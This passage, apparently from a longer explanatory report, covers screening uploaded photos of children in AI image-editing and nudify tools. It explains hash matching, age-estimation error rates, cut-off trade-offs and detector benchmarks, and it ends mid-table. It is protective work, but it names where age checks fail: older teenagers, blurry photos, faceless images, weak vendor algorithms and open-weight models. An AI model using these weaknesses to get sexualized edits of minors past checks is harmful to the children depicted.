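# Screening uploaded photos of real children in image-editing and nudify tools

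## What an edit of a child's photo involves and where it can be stopped

When a user uploads a photo to an AI image-editing tool and asks for a change, the tool can first judge whether the person in the photo is under 18. If it judges that they are, it refuses edits that would undress or sexualize them. This judgment is the input-side age check, which examines the uploaded photo rather than the edited image.

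Uploaded photos need screening because editing software is so general. A model that can replace a winter coat with a raincoat can also replace clothing with bare skin, and the technique does not depend on the person's age. Nudification is the use of AI to remove or alter a person's clothing in an ordinary photo so that the result is nude or sexualized. A nudify tool is any app, website or bot offered or used for this. Nudification no longer takes much skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, reports that commercial services need only an uploaded photo and a click.

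### Definitions

A child, or minor, is a person under 18. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material depicting the sexual abuse of a child, which can include AI-made pictures as well as photographs. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of an identifiable adult made or shared without that adult's consent. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, distinguish the two by the perceived age of the person depicted. Consent is relevant only to NCII, since CSAM is never consensual. NCII also requires a real person, whereas some definitions of CSAM include depictions of children who do not exist.

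Apparent age is how old a person looks in a photo. Actual age here means how old the person was when the photo was taken, so a picture of a woman at 13 is a picture of a child even if she is now 30. A 16-year-old may look 20, and the reverse also happens. An editing tool usually receives no birth date with a photo, so it has to rely on apparent age. How closely software can estimate actual age is a separate and difficult question.

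### How an editor changes the clothes and keeps the face

Inpainting is the oldest of the relevant techniques. The user, or a program that recognizes objects, marks a region of the photo, and the model replaces its contents, guided by the surrounding pixels and often by a written instruction. Many current models do this by diffusion. They start the region off as random noise and remove the noise in small steps, bringing the region closer to something that fits both the instruction and the rest of the picture. The photo outside the region stays essentially unchanged, so if the region covers only clothing, the face in the result is the original face. Mainstream photo editors offer inpainting as a standard feature, for example to remove a stranger from the background.

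Instruction-based editing doesn't require the user to mark a region. The user uploads a photo and describes the change, and the model generates a whole new image from the photo and the text. Developers train these models to preserve whatever the instruction does not mention. Because the model redraws the face too, it may change slightly, but the person should remain recognizable, since editing ordinary family photos also requires this.

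A face swap takes only the face from the target's photo, while the body and scene come from a different picture. Early programs located landmarks on both faces and warped one onto the other. Newer ones compute a compact numerical description of the target's face and render the face to match the other picture's lighting. Mai and colleagues note that abusers use face swaps to place a victim's face on existing nude imagery. Screening may therefore have to cover two uploads, and the child may appear in one of them only as a face. Style transfer re-renders an entire photo in a different look, and people can misuse it to make sexualized versions.

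A text-to-image model starts from words and noise, and the person it produces may resemble nobody. With inpainting and face swaps, the output may include a real person's likeness "by construction", as Mai and colleagues put it. The result shows a particular child, whom classmates and parents can recognize. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes two cases in which young people reported sexual videos of themselves that seemed to start from a normal, fully clothed selfie. Offenders used to rely on additional model training to produce a likeness of a specific child, but some newer models need only a single reference image.

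The targets of nudification also appear to be shifting from celebrities to other people. Mai and colleagues, citing Cui, Wu and Zhang, report that non-celebrities made up 55.8% of targets on 4chan, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of this increase may reflect where researchers looked, since earlier work concentrated on other communities, but it is also consistent with the spread of tools that work on anyone's photo.

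### Scale

Most writers cite counts from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse imagery online. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that in the first half of 2026 the analysts assessed 6,310 AI-made still images as illegal, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

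The rise in videos starts from almost nothing, and the total for 2025 was only 14% above the previous year's, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the two years' counts are comparable, stills must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to roughly 4,600 in 2025, which makes that year a low base for judging 2026. AI-made material is also a small part of the whole. The foundation received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made CSAM in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is about one in 640 of the 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds given in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The foundation's image counts do not necessarily represent unique children, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse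 Imagery*. The totals also cover every technique, so they don't show how many pictures began as an uploaded photo of a real child.

Reports from children themselves come closer to that. Report Remove is a confidential British service where under-18s can ask for help with nude or sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved imagery over the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, compared with 221 in 2025. The "fake" label rests on the child's belief and includes conventional photo manipulation as well as AI. But these are real, identifiable children, and presumably only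 a fraction of those affected, because a child has to know about the picture and be willing to report it.

### One upload, from the account to the edit

Suppose a pupil saves a classmate's first-day-of-term portrait from social media and opens an editing service. CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* (2026) warned parents about such pictures. The service has several chances to stop the edit, each based on different information.

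An edit starts with the user's account, where the company may hold a declared or verified age, payment details and a record of earlier violations. Some companies admit only adults. Anthropic, for example, restricts its own consumer services to users aged 18 and over, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. A working age limit would turn this pupil away, which is useful because children are among the people who misuse nudify tools against other children. It would not stop an adult with the same portrait, since it checks the age of the user and not of the person in the photo. Accounts also deter misuse by making users traceable. The Internet Watch Foundation found that users of dark web forums were largely unwilling to try Grok, xAI's chatbot, because they saw a serious risk of identification and arrest on a major platform.

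The next step is the written request. A text filter can block words that plainly ask for nudity or for sexual content involving a child. But it has no access to the photo, and many requests are innocent or abusive depending on who is in it. A change of outfit is routine when a clothes shop edits pictures of its adult models, but can be abusive when the photo shows a child. Mai and colleagues describe SafeGen-Bench, which tests video generators with texts and images that are harmless separately but likely to produce harmful output together. Users of one-click nudify services may write nothing at all, in which case there is no text to filter.

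The child first appears in the uploaded photo. Software can check the photo for signs that it is already abusive, or estimate the age of the person in it. Companies have far more experience screening for abusive photos than for age.

### Why hash matching passes an ordinary photo

The standard method for recognizing abusive images is hash matching. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Perceptual hashes are useful here because they are nearly the same for pictures that look nearly the same, so a resized copy still matches. One simple textbook version shrinks a picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a string of 64 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their strings differ and declares a match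 if the count is below a threshold. Deployed systems use more elaborate functions on the same principle.

Matching also requires a list of hashes. Analysts confirm that an image is CSAM before adding its hash, and companies compare new uploads against the list without needing the original images. The Internet Watch Foundation supplies such lists to its member companies.

The classmate's portrait and a family holiday picture match nothing on the list, because they are lawful photos that no analyst has had a reason to record. Loosening the threshold would only add false matches, since the portrait is a different picture from those listed, not a poor copy of one. Hash matching is still worth running at this stage because it can stop a user who uploads a known abuse image in order to alter it, though that is a different problem from nudification.

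Classifiers for new material, which score a picture for signs of abuse even if nobody has listed it before, only partly narrow the gap. Anthropic points developers to Thorn's Safer, a product that combines these classifiers with hash matching. But a portrait of a clothed child smiling at a camera shows no abuse for a classifier to find. The service must instead detect that the person is a child, which requires age estimation software that gives an age, or an under-18 or over-18 verdict, from a picture.

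### After the edit

An output check examines the edited image before the user receives it. Because it works on the actual result, it can catch nudity whatever the user wrote, even if they wrote nothing. Hash matching is again no help, since a newly generated image isn't on any list of known images. Age is also harder to judge at this stage because the model has generated a new body for the child. If that body looks adult, software may well estimate a higher age than it would have from the original photo.

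By the time an output check runs, the abusive image already exists, if only on the company's servers, and Mai and colleagues regard generating such an image as a revictimization in itself. Refusing the photo at upload prevents the tool from making the image. This seems to be the main argument for checking the photo first, but it is not a reason to drop the output check, which can catch what the earlier checks let through.

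If the edited picture leaves the editing tool, the remaining place to stop it is the platform where someone tries to post it. A different company often runs that platform and has no access to the original photo or the edit request. Once analysts have confirmed that a reported image is illegal, hash matching can help them get existing copies removed and block new ones before they are posted. This can happen only after someone has found the picture, and it may never reach copies that pupils share in private messages.

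All the checks before publication also depend on a company that sits between the user and the model and is willing to run them. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can't see what people do with them afterwards. Running such a model usually takes more technical skill than using a website, so checks on hosted tools still work much better against the pupil with the school portrait than against a determined offender. Operators of dedicated nudify services are a harder case because they control all these checkpoints and earn their money from the edits that the checks would refuse.

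## How software judges from a photo whether someone is under 18

A company that wants to screen uploaded photos needs software that judges whether the person shown is under 18 before the edit begins. Two rates describe how well the software does this. The miss rate is the share of photos of minors that it wrongly passes as adult. The false refusal rate is the share of photos of adults that it wrongly treats as showing minors. Researchers report both rates under various names, and some use "false positive" for an adult mistaken for a child, while others use it for a child accepted as an adult.

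### Finding the face and estimating an age

Most systems start with a face detector, a program that scans the picture and returns a box around each face. If the detector misses a face, later steps cannot estimate that person's age.

The program then crops each face and aligns it by rotating and scaling the crop so that the eyes and mouth are in about the same place in every crop. Alignment makes faces easier to compare, but cropping removes most of the evidence of the person's height, build and clothing, and nearly all of the surroundings.

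*Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern estimator. It takes an aligned crop of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 196 small squares. An image encoder with 87 million parameters, which other researchers had already trained on faces, condenses the squares into 512 numbers. A much smaller network, with under a million parameters, converts those numbers into an age and is the only part trained on the photos with known ages.

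The network gives a probability to every whole age from 0 to 101. The estimate is the average of those ages, weighted by their probabilities:

estimated age = (0 × p₀) + (1 × p₁) + … + (101 × p₁₀₁)

Suppose the network gives a 50% probability that the person in a photo is 16 and a 50% probability that they are 20. The estimate is 18, the same as if the network had put all the probability on 18. A tool with a cut-off age of 18 treats anyone with a lower estimate as a minor, so it would pass this person as an adult despite the network's 50% probability that they are a child.

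A system needs to attach some measure of confidence to its age estimate. Amazon Rekognition Image, a commercial service, returns an age range for each face instead of a single number. The model built by Gaul and colleagues outputs an estimate with its typical error, and separate probabilities that the person is under 12, 15, 18 and 21. These figures are also estimates, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a photo is unlike those it was trained on.

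When a photo shows several people, the tool has to combine their results. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) tried two rules on Amazon's age ranges. One flags the photo if the lower end of any face's range is below 18, and the other if the midpoint is. If a mother's range is 38 to 46 and her daughter's is 15 to 22, the lower-end rule flags the photo, but the midpoint rule passes it because the daughter's midpoint is 18.5.

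Under both rules the youngest-looking face decides. That seems sensible when the tool can't tell whom the user wants to edit, but it makes false alarms more likely in group photos of adults. If software mistakes one adult face in 20 for a child's and the mistakes are independent, it has a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake in a photo of ten adults (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Faces in the same photo share lighting and resolution, so the errors are probably correlated, which would make the true figure lower.

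### An age or a yes-or-no answer

A developer can also train a classifier to judge directly whether a person is under 18, without estimating their age. This focuses the training on telling minors from adults, whereas an age estimator is trained to reduce its errors on 60-year-olds as well as the errors on teenagers that matter here. However, the classifier has a fixed age limit, while an estimated age can be compared with any cut-off.

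Gaul and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same encoder. They trained on about 300,000 photos from public face collections, which contain few children under 15. A model trained on such a collection tends to classify uncertain cases as adults. They had to raise the plain age estimator's cut-off from 18 to 32 to reduce its miss rate to 1% on their main test.

They then added a direct under-18 output, held the miss rate at 1%, and measured precision, the share of people flagged as minors who really are minors. Precision was 45% for the plain age estimator and 58% with the under-18 output. It reached 60% in a version with four age limits, trained on an age-balanced selection of photos that left out one unreliable celebrity collection. Four in ten of the people that version flagged were still adults. Precision also depends on the proportion of minors in the test, so the same model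 would be less precise in an editing tool that receives relatively few photos of children.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the largest public evaluation, found, however, that dedicated yes-or-no functions did no better than comparing an estimated age with the limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs this open-ended test, and developers anywhere can submit both yes-or-no functions and age estimators free of charge.

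Differences in training data may explain why these results seem to conflict. Gaul and colleagues' training data had badly skewed their age estimator, and adding an under-18 output corrected part of the skew. Commercial developers may have already corrected theirs with better data. When Gaul and colleagues tried an under-18 classifier without an age estimate, its precision on their harder test was 44%, compared with 51% for the combined model. A yes-or-no output seems to work best alongside age estimation, and the choice of training photos probably matters more than which of the two methods a developer uses.

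### Asking a model about the whole picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. A developer can ask it whether the picture contains a child. The software doesn't have to find or crop a face first, so the model can use cues such as a small hand, a body seen from behind or a row of school desks.

Testing this requires pictures in which the face is not always visible, but earlier datasets for detecting children contained only faces. Kireev and colleagues therefore built the Image-Caption Children in the Wild dataset. They began with 2.27 million captioned images from the web, used an object detector to keep the 951,217 that showed people, and drew 10,000 of those at random. Two of the researchers labelled every picture. They marked it "child" if they thought, judging only by appearance, that at least one person in it was more likely than not under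 18. Drawings, statues and partly visible bodies counted. They labelled 1,675 pictures as showing a child and 8,262 as not showing one, and could not agree on the other 63.

They ran three detectors on this set. The image detector applied the lower-end rule to Amazon's age estimates for faces, and the text detector gave only the caption to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The third flagged a picture if either of the others did. It found 75.3% of the child images, the best detection rate of the three, and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the other images.

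In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) later compared more than 20 methods to find out whether developers can remove all pictures of children from the data used to train image generators. This task differs from screening uploads but depends on the same kind of detector. They reused the 10,000 pictures and labelled 2,000 more from LAION-Face, a web collection of images in which software had found a face. Of these, 237 showed a child. The table gives the main results. Its first three rows come from Kireev and colleagues, and the others come from Creţu and colleagues.

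| Test set | Method | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the Wild | DeepSeek-V3, caption only | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Children in the Wild | Amazon, faces only | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Children in the Wild | Amazon or DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| Children in the Wild | LLaVA-7B, picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Children in the Wild | LLaVA-7B with caption, or keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
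| LAION-Face sample | Amazon, faces only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face sample | Amazon or DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The 93.9% detection rate is the highest in the study, but the method flags more than a third of the pictures that contain no child. This is partly because it searches for 556 words for children even inside longer words, so "brat" matches "celebration". The method also needs a caption, which a photo uploaded for editing usually lacks. The user's request can't always replace the caption, because it describes the edit and may not describe the person.

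The picture-only results are more relevant to an editing tool. LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, found 87.9% of the child images in the mixed web pictures. Amazon's face-age estimates can't match this at any cut-off, because Amazon's software found no face in 15.5% of the child images and the researchers' rule treated a picture without a face as a picture without a child. This limited detection to 84.5%, and getting close to that limit meant wrongly flagging 72.1% of the pictures without a child. Raising detection from 64.1% to 74.9% multiplied the wrong flags by 5.5, to about 28% of those pictures.

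LLaVA's training data included 1,983 of the pictures, which could have affected the results. When Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without those pictures, the detection rates changed by only two or three percentage points.

Amazon does far better on the LAION-Face sample, at 86.1%, probably because that set consists of pictures with detectable faces, though the two sets differ in other ways too. If so, how much a vision-language model would help depends on what users upload. It would add much less for school portraits than for holiday snapshots taken from a distance.

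Checking age would hardly delay a single edit. LLaVA took about 0.16 seconds per picture on a graphics processor, while Amazon's service took about half a second and charged a tenth of a cent per picture. At those speeds, checking billions of training images would take prohibitively long.

However, a plain "yes" doesn't identify which person is the child, so a toddler in the background can block an edit to an adult in front. It also gives the tool no age to compare with a stricter cut-off, although a developer with access to the model's internal scores can set a cut-off on the probability of a "yes" instead. Published scores vary widely with the test. Creţu and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Caetano and colleagues in which vision-language models detected 99.0% of children, but that study left out drawings and counted only child images whose captions contained words such as "children"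 or "family", which are presumably the pictures in which the child is most obvious.

### What body, clothing and setting add

When the face is turned away, tiny or outside the frame, body proportions may still distinguish a young child from an adult. Height also helps if something of known size is nearby. These cues are much weaker for teenagers, many of whom have reached adult height and build.

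Some age estimators, such as MiVOLO, use both the face and the body to predict each person's age. Creţu and colleagues tested MiVOLO's face-only and face-and-body versions, and both found fewer children in the mixed web pictures than LLaVA did. The comparison can't show why LLaVA found more. It may have benefited from seeing bodies or settings, or from recognizing drawings, which face software handles badly.

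Clothing and setting are indirect evidence of age. A model that uses them relies on who usually appears in such scenes, so it can be wrong about a particular person. A classroom makes it more likely that a picture contains children, but there is usually a teacher in it as well. Adults sometimes wear school uniforms to costume parties. Formal clothes or adult surroundings can make a teenager seem older.

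Kireev and colleagues found the same weakness when DeepSeek-V3 judged captions. It flagged one about a "baby bump" and another about a loft "with twins", though neither picture showed a child. It also missed captions that strongly implied children, including one about high school students standing by a locker. Checking both captions and faces caught more of the child images than checking either alone, since 11.2% were caught only by the caption and 29.4% only by the face.

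An editing tool also needs a policy for pictures where it finds a person but no usable face. Accepting them all would leave the same 15.5% gap as in the Amazon detector. Refusing them all would also turn away adults photographed from behind, so using a vision-language model to check only these pictures seems like a reasonable compromise.

### How large the errors are around 18

In 2014 the best algorithm that NIST tested was off by 4.3 years on average and came within five years of the true age for 67% of the people pictured. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* reports that by the agency's update of 6 November 2026, the leading algorithm's average error was down to 2.3 years on about 6.2 million Mexican visa photos of people aged 0 to 90. Its estimates were within three years of the true age 71% of the time.

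The average error is smaller for children. The best algorithm, a different product for each age group, was off by 0.91 years for those aged 12 and under, 1.45 years for ages 13 to 17 and 2.6 years for adults of 18 to 64. Faces change faster in childhood, so a young child's age is easier to estimate and a low age limit is easier to enforce. With the same model and a miss rate of about 1%, Gaul and colleagues had a precision of 88% for detecting under-12s but only 56% for under-18s.

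An average error of 1.45 years would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.8 years if errors followed a bell curve with no bias in either direction. With the cut-off at 18, the software would then pass as adults roughly 39% of people aged seventeen and a half, 20% of those aged sixteen and a half and 3% of those aged fourteen and a half. Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly, but no estimator of this kind can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

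Hanaoka and colleagues measured how often software judges people of each age to be 25 or older, a threshold commonly used to leave a safety margin where the legal limit is 18. The photos come from applications in immigration offices, and the table below averages the results across both sexes and six regions of birth. Its rows show the algorithms with the lowest, middle and highest rates for 17-year-olds among the 33 covered by the test in August 2025.

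| Algorithm | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Ondato-001 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 16.9% | 24.8% |
| Hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 66.3% | 71.7% |

For ages 14 to 17, these figures are miss rates. Even with a seven-year margin, the middle algorithm passed about one 17-year-old in 13, five times the rate for 14-year-olds. A test whose minors are mostly 13 or 14 will therefore make any product look better than it would with older minors. From 18 upwards, the figures are the shares of adults correctly accepted, and they are low. The middle algorithm turned away three quarters of the 20-year-olds.

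Accuracy varies greatly between products, as it does with age. A company that buys age estimation software without checking which algorithm it uses could get one that fails on 2% of 17-year-olds or one that fails on half of them. Updates can also make a product worse for children. Biometric Update reports that a new version from the company Shufti improved on people aged 65 and over, while its average error for children rose from 2.9 years to 11.9.

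The average error also doesn't show whether software estimates people as too old or too young. Taking a 17-year-old girl for 14 and taking her for 20 are both three-year errors, but the first makes the tool refuse the edit, as it should, while the second may let it undress her in the photo. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* says software generally estimates younger people as too old and older people as too young. Two algorithms with leading overall accuracy, ROC-002 and Yoti-004, markedly overestimated teenagers' ages. This pattern would arise if a model's uncertain estimates shifted towards the middle of the ages in its training data. Innovatrics-004, the best performer on teenagers in the latest results, is an exception and tends to estimate people as about 0.3 years too young.

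### Sex, region of birth, skin tone and make-up

Software mistakes teenage girls for adults more often than it does teenage boys. In the application photos, Hanaoka and colleagues found that Idemia-002 judged 0.9% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, compared with 0.2% of boys. Yoti-001 made this error for 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys. A few products showed the reverse, including Neurotechnology-000, with error rates of 17.8% for girls and 24.8% for boys. The gap can be small, as in the latest results on airport photos, where the leading algorithm, from Intellicheck, judged 0.3% of underage girls and 0.2% of underage boys to be 25 or older.

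Region of birth can make a bigger difference. Innovatrics-001 judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with about 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 1.4% of those born in East Asia. For boys of that age, the rates were 2% for East Africa and close to zero for the other two regions. Some of these groups are small and the margins of error are wide, but Biometric Update also reports that leading algorithms generally give higher age estimates for people born in East Africa. In the November results, every algorithm judged some groups to be older than others relative to their real ages. The smallest gap between an algorithm's oldest-judged and youngest-judged groups was 2.0 years on average, which is larger than the best algorithm's average error for teenagers.

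Region of birth is only a proxy for ethnicity, and an even weaker one for skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to extract skin tone from the photos because they considered this technically unreliable and expected age software to respond to many other features that differ between populations, such as cheekbones and jaw shape. Their data therefore can't be used to separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of these other features.

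Gaul and colleagues used another program to guess the race of the people in their test photos. Their model missed about 6% of the minors labelled Black or Asian and under 1% of those labelled white. Detection remained high in all groups, as they say, but the model was still several times as likely to miss a minor labelled Black or Asian as one labelled white. The comparison isn't fair, though, because many of the white minors come from a collection of children's portraits and are 6 to 9 years old, an age that is easy to classify, while many photos of Black and Asian people come from sources with poorer image quality. The gap is more a reason to test a product on the kinds of children whose photos it will screen than a measurement of bias.

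Make-up can change how old someone looks and may contribute to the difference between girls and boys. Hanaoka and colleagues say they did not measure the effect of cosmetics, so their figures cannot show whether it does.

### Pose and image quality

Gaul and colleagues found that, among people of similar age, error changed little as heads turned sideways, as long as the detector found the face. Their model's precision was 92% on strongly turned faces, far above its overall figure, but this reflects the mix of photos. Of the 2,914 faces they chose for extreme pose, 2,521 came from the children's portraits, so nearly anyone the model flagged was bound to be a minor.

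Poor image quality is a more serious problem. On blurry, low-contrast and washed-out photos, the same model's precision dropped to between 21% and 31%, and it missed 3% to 7% of the minors. Such photos show less of the fine detail of skin and features that the software can use.

Hanaoka and colleagues compared the errors of age-estimation algorithms on application photos and on webcam photos taken at border crossings. The webcam photos have less frontal faces and lower contrast. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error rose from 3.4 years on application photos to 5.6 on webcam photos for Jumio-000, and from 3.3 to 4.3 for Yoti-003. Idemia-001's error hardly changed. The researchers did not determine which defect in the photos caused the increase. Eyeglasses also raised the error for four of the six algorithms in their original comparison.

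The problem of resolution seems solvable, at least for some products. The agency tests it by varying the number of pixels between a person's eyes. According to Biometric Update, Paravision's latest algorithm cut the difference in its results between the best and worst resolutions from 1.0 year to 0.1. The test photos are all police booking photos of white men aged 18 to 30, so it is unknown whether the same holds for a small picture of a 15-year-old girl.

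### How the test photos differ from uploads

No test set described here consists of pictures that people submitted to an editing tool. The agency's collections are very large and come with recorded ages, but they hold official photos, generally of one person who is aware of the camera. The classmate's school portrait resembles these photos fairly closely, but a group selfie at a party, or a screenshot of one, does not.

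Gaul and colleagues used two sets of photos. The main one, ASORES-39k, has 38,924 photos, of which 28% are police mugshots, 27% come from the celebrity collection with unreliable ages, and 16% are the children's portraits. The harder set, ASWIFT-20k, deliberately gathers photos with extreme poses, strong expressions and poor image quality from the same kinds of source. Both sets resemble everyday photos more than visa pictures do, but every image is a cropped face, so neither set tests what happens when a system fails to find the face.

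The web pictures that Kireev and colleagues collected cover that failure. They also include many things an editing tool would rarely need to protect, such as statues and cartoons. The labels record apparent age, so a teenager who looks adult counts as "no child". The detection rate of 87.9% therefore measures agreement with two careful human observers. The same model could well catch a smaller share of people who are actually under 18, with most of the additional misses among older teenagers.

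Age-estimation software can be much less accurate on photos unlike those it was trained on. Gaul and colleagues trained one model only on mugshots. Its estimates were off by an average of 3.2 years on other mugshots and 9.4 years on UTKFace, a collection with varied poses and lighting. When they trained a model on six collections together, the error on UTKFace was 4.2 years. Products trained on a broad mix of photos should lose less accuracy on unfamiliar uploads, but accuracy on one type of photo is still weak evidence of accuracy on another.

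Yoti, a British age-checking company, trains its software mainly on close-cropped selfies. On its own selfies, it reports that only 0.04% of 14- to 17-year-olds pass as 25 or older. Hanaoka and colleagues tested an earlier Yoti algorithm, Yoti-003, on application photos, and 0.8% of the boys and 5.6% of the girls passed. The difference may be partly due to newer software and partly to Yoti having run the selfie test itself. But Yoti also warns that results are comparable only when the image conditions are similar. Photos uploaded to a nudify tool come from somebody else's camera roll or social media page, and the children in them have no part in the process, unlike people who take a selfie for an age check and want the software to work.

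## Choosing the cut-off age: children missed and adults refused

A tool's cut-off age determines whether it treats the person in a photo as a minor or an adult. Someone the software estimates to be 19.4 counts as an adult if the cut-off is 18, but as a minor if it is 21. Because estimates for teenagers are often a few years out, a company may choose 21 or 25, so that a 16-year-old passes only if the software badly overestimates their age. The higher cut-off also means that the tool treats more young-looking adults as minors.

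### The two error rates

For a given set of photos and a given cut-off:

miss rate = photos of minors with an estimate at or above the cut-off ÷ all photos of minors

false refusal rate = photos of adults with an estimate below the cut-off ÷ all photos of adults

Raising the cut-off can only lower the miss rate and raise the false refusal rate, or leave them unchanged. A company needs a better age estimator to improve both at once.

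Both rates depend on the ages of the people tested. A tester can make the false refusal rate look small by including many 50-year-olds, whom software rarely mistakes for children. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), a study of software that checks the ages people declare when they register for identity documents, warns that its error rates cover the whole population and would be higher among people near the threshold. Rates for single ages, like those in the previous section, avoid this problem.

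### A worked example

Suppose that a hypothetical age-estimation program's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. Its errors would average 2.8 years in size. That is within the range Hanaoka and colleagues found when they tested 33 algorithms on application photos of 18- to 24-year-olds, where average errors ran from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

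With a cut-off of 18, the tool passes a 16-year-old if the software overestimates their age by at least two years. If the software's errors are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, this happens 28% of the time (2 ÷ 3.5 = 0.57 standard deviations). The tool refuses a 22-year-old if the software underestimates their age by more than four years (1.14 standard deviations), which happens 13% of the time.

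With a cut-off of 25, the tool accepts the 16-year-old only if it overestimates their age by at least nine years (2.57 standard deviations), which has a chance of about 0.5%. But it refuses the 22-year-old 80% of the time, because it must overestimate their age by at least three years (0.86 standard deviations) to accept them.

The tool refuses a person of age a with probability Φ((cut-off − a) ÷ 3.5), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations, and otherwise passes them. The table applies this formula to two minors and two adults.

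| Cut-off | 16-year-old passed | 17-year-old passed | 22-year-old refused | 30-year-old refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28% | 39% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 8% | 13% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 80% | 8% |
| 28 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 96% | 28% |

Large overestimates, which a high cut-off is supposed to guard against, are more common in practice than this curve predicts. Regula-000 had the lowest average error on those 18- to 24-year-olds, at 2.2 years. If its errors were normally distributed and equally large for 16-year-olds, it would judge about one 16-year-old in 1,800 to be 25 or older. Hanaoka and colleagues measured 1.2%, or about one in 80. This is probably partly because software overestimates some groups of teenagers and underestimates others, and mixing several shifted bell curves produces more extreme errors than a single curve. The example shows how the trade-off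 works, but a company that used it to set a cut-off would miss far more children than it expected.

### What a higher cut-off costs in practice

Hanaoka and colleagues summarize the trade-off with two averages of measured error rates. Their "ineffectiveness" is the miss rate averaged over ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the younger ages. Their "inconvenience" is the false refusal rate averaged over ages 18 to 71, with equal weight on each age. The table gives both for the three algorithms whose results by single age appear in the previous section.

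| Algorithm | Average | Cut-off 22 | Cut-off 25 | Cut-off 28 | Cut-off 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | Minors missed | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Idemia-002 | Adults refused | 8.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% | 25.1% |
| Ondato-001 | Minors missed | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Ondato-001 | Adults refused | 4.3% | 10.3% | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| Hzailu-001 | Minors missed | 50.1% | 29.3% | 12.6% | 4.3% |
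| Hzailu-001 | Adults refused | 2.2% | 4.8% | 10.7% | 19.6% |

For Ondato-001, each three-year increase in the cut-off age cuts the share of minors missed to about a fifth of its previous level and adds six or seven percentage points to the share of adults refused. Raising the cut-off from 22 to 25 catches nearly nine more minors in every hundred, while raising it from 28 to 31 catches fewer than one more and adds slightly more refusals than the earlier increase.

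The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the cut-off age, and a company can't make up for a poor estimator just by raising the cut-off. Idemia-002 with a cut-off of 22 misses fewer minors than Hzailu-001 with a cut-off of 31, and refuses fewer than half as many adults.

Most of the refusals come from the buffer between 18 and the cut-off, though, so better software alone wouldn't remove them. The measure gives equal weight to each of the 54 years of age from 18 to 71, and seven of them, 18 to 24, are below a cut-off of 25. Even a perfect estimator would refuse 7 ÷ 54 = 13% of adults on this measure, close to what Idemia-002 and Ondato-001 do. With a cut-off of 31, it would refuse 24%. But a more accurate estimator would let the company use a smaller buffer. Because all ages count equally, the averages also understate refusals for an editing tool if its users mostly upload photos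 of people in their twenties.

The word "inconvenience" comes from age checks in shops, where a refusal isn't final. If a shop challenges anyone who looks under 25, a 22-year-old can show an identity card and buy the drink. An editing tool has no such second step, because the person in the photo may not be the user, and even a genuine identity card wouldn't prove how old they were in the picture.

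### How many flags are correct

A company can't work out from the two error rates alone how many of its flags are correct, because that also depends on the share of uploads that show minors.

In another illustrative case, a tool receives 100,000 photos, 5% of which show minors. The check detects 94% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Photos | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults |
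|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 5,000 | 4,700 | 300 |
| Adults | 95,000 | 4,750 | 90,250 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,450 | 90,550 |

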